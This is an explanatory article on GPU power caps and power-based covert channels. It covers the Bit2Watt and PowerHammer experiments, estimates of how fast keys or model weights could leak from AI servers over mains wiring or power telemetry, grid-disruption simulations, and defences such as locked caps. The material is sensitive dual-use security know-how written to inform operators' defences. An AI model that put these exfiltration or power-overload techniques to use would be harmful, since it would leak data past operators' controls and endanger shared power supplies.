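A power cap affects a GPU only when the GPU would otherwise exceed it. In *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) ran small language models on an NVIDIA H200, a 700-watt GPU. While a model wrote a single answer of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the GPU drew between 150 and 215 watts under every cap from 280 to 700 watts.

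The largest change that a job can normally cause is the gap between the GPU's idle draw and its cap:

```
swing = cap - idle draw
```

NVIDIA's sample output for the DGX B200 shows a GPU drawing about 64 watts under a 700-watt cap. A job heavy enough to reach the cap would raise the draw by about 636 watts. Under a 200-watt cap, the lowest the GPU accepts, the increase would be about 136 watts.

NVIDIA's sample reading may be too low for a typical B200. *The Model Parking Tax* (Vadari, 2026) measured 182 watts on a B200 with no program loaded. The older H100 idled at 72 watts, which is much closer to the sample.

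| Cap per GPU | Swing from 64 W idle: one GPU | Eight GPUs | Swing from 182 W idle: one GPU | Eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 W | 936 W | 7,488 W | 818 W | 6,544 W |
| 700 W | 636 W | 5,088 W | 518 W | 4,144 W |
| 400 W | 336 W | 2,688 W | 218 W | 1,744 W |
| 200 W | 136 W | 1,088 W | 18 W | 144 W |

A GPU may draw more than its power cap allows, so a 200-watt cap may be a weaker defence than Vadari's figure suggests. By that figure, the cap leaves only 18 watts per GPU. Vadari found that merely opening a program on an idle B200 raised its draw to 234 watts, because the GPU switched to a high clock speed, but didn't test whether a low cap would prevent this. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that an H200 drew about 250 watts under a 200-watt cap when its work used memory heavily. The GPU had already slowed its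 processing cores to their lowest speed and couldn't reduce its draw any further.

Short bursts can also exceed a cap, because the GPU slows down only after its draw has passed the limit (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026, *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving*).

### What a lower cap costs

A moderate cut in power usually slows AI training by a smaller percentage than the power saved. In *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026) trained language models on 8 to 32 H200s under caps from 200 to 700 watts. They divided the percentage of power saved by the percentage of speed lost. For dense models, which use all their weights for every token, the median ratio was 1.27, so saving 30 percent of the power would slow training by about 24 percent. The best ratio, 2.10, came from fine-tuning mixture-of-experts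 models, which use only some of their weights for each token. At that ratio, the same saving would slow training by about 14 percent.

Very low caps slow cards much more. On the H100 and H200, Ujeniya and colleagues found that raising the cap from 200 to 400 watts increased speed a lot, but above 500 watts each extra 100 watts added only about 10 percent. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found that on cards from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, a 400-watt cap didn't slow a model that was answering one request, but a 300-watt cap made it 3.1 times slower.

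None of these experiments put a B200 under a 200-watt cap. If the GPU needs 182 watts to idle, that cap would leave only 18 watts for calculations, and the GPU would probably be very slow. A cap low enough to hide the workload would make the server nearly useless for training.

### Bit2Watt: changing GPU power with ordinary jobs

*Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) measured how fast an ordinary job can change a GPU's power draw. The attacker it considers rents GPUs in a shared data centre and has no administrator rights. The attacker's main aim is to disrupt the electricity supply, and leaking data is secondary.

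One test job was a purpose-written program that switched between heavy calculation and near idleness. The other hid changes in power draw inside the training of a language model, GPT-2, by varying how much work the GPU had to do. The hidden version caused larger changes, but an attacker can't precisely set their frequency, because it depends on how the training runs.

The table gives the highest frequency for three of the six GPU models they tested, with the size of the power change.

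| GPU | Purpose-written program | Hidden in model training |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 6,000 Hz, 248 W | 3,000 Hz, 355 W |
| A100 | 5,000 Hz, 135 W | 3,000 Hz, 215 W |
| Tesla V100 | 3,000 Hz, 124 W | 2,000 Hz, 210 W |

Ji and colleagues took these measurements on real hardware, but inside the computer, on the 12-volt wires that feed the graphics card, so they don't show how much of the signal reaches the wall socket. The frequency also isn't a data rate. Even if a receiver on those wires could read one bit from each of 6,000 cycles per second, sending a terabyte of model weights would take 42 years, though a 256-bit key would take less than a tenth of a second.

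Ji and colleagues sent data from a GPU through radio noise rather than over the mains. They switched the GPU's load at one frequency for a 0 and another for a 1, and picked up the resulting noise with a near-field antenna, which works close to the source. They sent 100 bits per second, a rate at which a 256-bit key would take about 2.6 seconds. All 50 bits of the test message arrived correctly. The test was short, but it shows that a job can send data this way without any command to the GPU's power controls.

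The paper's most serious results come from simulations. In one, 1,000 GPUs changed their power together on a 1-megawatt local grid that got 90 percent of its electricity from solar panels and similar sources. Current distortion reached 46.8 percent, compared with a guideline of 13 percent, and the grid became unstable. A simulation of the European transmission network ended with about 81 percent of the load disconnected.

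The local simulation assumed that all 1,000 GPUs changed power at the same instant. Ji and colleagues estimated that timing errors of about a tenth of a millisecond would weaken a 2,000-hertz signal by roughly 20 percent. Their largest physical attack test used six GPUs on a laboratory supply of about 8 kilowatts. The test distorted the current, but that is not evidence that an attacker could black out a region.

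### Workload against the cap command

An attacker who can run jobs can't send signals any faster by using the power cap command. A 5,000-hertz signal on an A100 switches between high and low power every 0.1 milliseconds, and commands to the GPU take much longer than that.

| Way of changing a GPU's power | Time for one change |
|---|---|
| Workload, A100 | 0.1 milliseconds |
| Clock-speed command, A100 | 8.4 milliseconds on average |
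| Clock-speed command, GH200 | 32 milliseconds on average |
| Large cut in the cap, AMD MI300X | Allow hundreds of milliseconds |
| One of the DGX B300's power caps | 1 to 2 seconds |

The clock-speed figures come from *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning* (2026), which also found that some changes took seconds. *Methodology for GPU Frequency Switching Latency Measurement* (2025) likewise puts GPU clock changes at tens to hundreds of milliseconds. In *Power Aware Dynamic Reallocation For Inference* (2026), Jiang, Chowdhary and colleagues cut the AMD GPU's cap by 47 percent and found that its power draw took some time to fall to the new limit. Their software therefore waits hundreds of milliseconds before it gives the freed power to another GPU.

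The rows describe different machines, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, the workload on the A100 is more than 80 times as fast as the average clock command on the same model, and about 10,000 times as fast as a one-second cap.

### PowerHammer: data over mains wiring

In an earlier experiment, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (*PowerHammer*, 2018) wrote a program that raised and lowered the load on a computer's processor cores without needing administrator rights. A sensor clipped around a mains power cable measured the resulting changes in current.

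Researchers placed one sensor on the sending computer's power cable and another in the main electrical panel, where many devices share the same wiring. The sending computers were a desktop, an IBM server with two 750-watt power supplies, and a Raspberry Pi.

| Sender and measuring point | Bits per second | Wrong bits | 256-bit key | 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop, own cable | 1,000 | 0% | 0.26 seconds | 254 years |
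| Server, own cable | 100 | 0% | 2.6 seconds | 2,535 years |
| Server, own cable | 333 | 4.8% | 0.8 seconds | 761 years |
| Server, own cable | 500 | 26% | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Desktop, electrical panel | 3 | 0% | 85 seconds | 84,500 years |
| Desktop, electrical panel | 10 | 4.2% | 26 seconds | 25,350 years |

The times leave out error correction and the extra bits that mark and check each block of data. Guri and colleagues used 44 bits to carry 32 bits of data, so a 256-bit key sent at 3 bits per second would take about two minutes. At 10 bits per second, about 11 of the key's bits would arrive wrong, so the attacker would need to add error correction.

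Guri and colleagues also tried a signal with eight frequencies instead of two and reported a rate of 4,000 bits per second. Their formula gives 3,000, and they reported no error rate for that signal, so 1,000 bits per second is the better-supported figure.

Running the program in a virtual machine didn't stop the signal, but it limited the usable frequencies to 7,000 hertz. Other programs on the same computer interfered with the signal more. Playing a video, typing or making a backup weakened it by about a quarter, while heavy calculations greatly increased the errors. An AI server does heavy calculations most of the time, so a job would have trouble sending the signal if it shared the server with other jobs, but not if it had the server to itself.

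The results at the cable apply to an attacker who can fit a sensor inside the server hall. At the panel, PowerHammer tested only the desktop, so it has no server measurement for an attacker who can reach only that point. Modern GPU servers can change their draw by kilowatts, far more than a 2018 desktop, which should make the signal stronger. But neither PowerHammer nor Bit2Watt sent data from a GPU over mains wiring.

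### Power supplies and backup batteries

A server's power supply turns mains current into the steady low voltage that chips need. It also stores a little energy, which evens out very fast changes in power draw. Ji and colleagues followed their signal from the GPU towards the grid and found that the power supply removed more of the high frequencies than any other stage, but slightly strengthened frequencies below about 300 hertz.

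The uninterruptible power supply (UPS), the battery-backed equipment that keeps servers running during a power cut, had the next large effect. It weakened high frequencies too, but strengthened some between 200 and 700 hertz, so a UPS does not reliably remove the signal. The voltage inside the UPS also became less steady, with its ripple rising from 0.45 to 2.82 percent.

Ordinary power supplies let some fast signals through. PowerHammer worked at frequencies between 5,000 and 24,000 hertz, and enough of its signal got through for the sensor to read. Guri and colleagues explain that most mains filters target much higher frequencies, because regulations limit electrical noise only above 150,000 or 450,000 hertz. An operator who buys filters against covert channels should check that they work at frequencies this low.

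No filter of this kind hides a slow change in power draw. If the GPUs use five more kilowatts for a minute, the building has to supply nearly all of that energy, because little is stored along the way. A signal of one bit per second is slow enough to pass through the power supply, yet it could still leak a key within minutes.

The attacker may not need a sensor to receive a slow signal, because data centres already measure their power. Ji and colleagues list rack power strips that report readings once a second. At two readings per bit, someone who could see those reports would receive a 256-bit key in about eight and a half minutes. An operator should keep power readings inside the air gap, or release only averages over long periods.

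### Shared circuits and other machines

An attacker who measures farther from the server picks up noise from more of the other equipment on the wire. In Guri and colleagues' laboratory, the signal peaked at more than 20 milliamps at the computer's cable. At the panel it was between 0.15 and 0.3 milliamps, amid noise from other computers, network equipment, lights and a television. Such signals lose only about 10 decibels per kilometre of wire, so noise limits the range more than distance does.

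AI servers make a lot of this noise. In *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a set of power recordings, a server running a language model on four A100s drew about 1,150 watts most of the time, and its power draw jumped by about 400 watts every 5.3 seconds. The same model caused jumps every 2.8 seconds on H100s and every 2.5 seconds on H200s. A receiver could mistake these jumps for part of a message.

When many servers vary independently, their ups and downs partly cancel, so the total noise grows only with the square root of their number:

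```
total noise = noise of one server x square root of number of servers
```

Suppose 1,000 servers share a supply and the power draw of each typically varies by 400 watts, independently of the others. Their total draw then varies by about 12.6 kilowatts, roughly three times the 4.1-kilowatt swing of one eight-GPU server with each GPU capped at 700 watts. The receiver could learn very little from a single reading of the total.

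However, with independent readings every five seconds, averaging about 150 readings per bit would reduce the receiver's errors to roughly 2 percent. Each bit would take 12.5 minutes and a key a little over two days. Ten servers working in step would produce ten times the signal, so two readings per bit would be enough and a key would take about 43 minutes. A cluster operator can coordinate the servers this way by scheduling jobs.

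These are rough estimates, and real noise may be worse for the attacker. Large training jobs make many servers change power together, so their variations add up instead of cancelling out. *Lit Silicon* (2025) notes that language-model training causes large power swings. An attacker inside such a job could also hide a signal among these swings.

### Detecting and weakening the signal

An operator's usual tools are too slow to detect the fastest signals. A meter needs more than two readings per cycle to recognise a repeating change, so a 6,000-hertz signal requires more than 12,000 readings a second. Ji and colleagues got at most 450 a second from NVIDIA's own software and 1,000 from a BMC. Their detector worked poorly with these readings and much better with sensors on the power line and near the GPU's voltage regulator. It also had more trouble detecting the signal hidden in training than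 the one from the purpose-written program.

Ordinary meters can pick up slow signals, but these signals look much like normal work. An alarm on every job that alternates between busy and idle would flag many harmless programs.

Guri and colleagues suggest adding random work to hide a signal, but this takes computing time from real jobs. A device that adds random loads at the electrical panel avoids this, but it doesn't protect the cable between the server and the panel. GPU power smoothing and rack batteries are more promising because they even out the power draw.

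### What a locked cap protects

Locking the cap matters most against an attacker who can't run jobs. Someone who has no account on the servers but has taken over a BMC or the power-management software could change the power draw of other people's jobs by adjusting the cap. The operator would find no suspicious program on the GPUs, only jobs that sometimes ran slower. With the cap locked, that attacker would need another control or a way to run jobs.

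Locking the power cap also takes away an attacker's most direct way to set power draw precisely. In Ujeniya and colleagues' tests, a GPU doing heavy matrix calculations drew almost exactly the power its cap allowed, so an attacker who could change the cap could use several settings as clearly separated signal levels. Power levels are harder to set through the workload alone, because Ujeniya and colleagues found that the same kind of work could draw up to 100 watts more or less depending on the numbers in the calculation.

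Locking the cap at a lower value gives some further protection. With an idle draw of 182 watts, lowering the cap from 700 to 400 watts cuts the swing between idle and the cap from 518 watts to 218. In steady noise, the number of readings needed for each bit rises with the square of the factor by which the swing shrinks, so the receiver would need about 5.6 times as many. If the receiver had to rely on averaging, a key that took two days to receive would take about 11. At the server's cable, where the signal is much clearer, the same cap might make little difference.

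Protecting the power budget is the stronger reason for a lock, since many data centres rely on caps to keep total draw within the supply. *Prediction-Based Power Oversubscription in Cloud Platforms* (2020) describes a test in which a server went well above 250 watts without a cap and stayed below 230 with one. An attacker who removed the caps across a busy data centre could overload its supply.

If twenty DGX B200 servers shared a 120-kilowatt supply, for example, an attacker who raised each server's cap from 6 to 12 kilowatts would let them draw twice what the supply can deliver. Circuit breakers might then cut power to the whole row, stopping every job on it. A lock that blocks increases to the caps prevents this even when the attacker can run any workload on all twenty servers.
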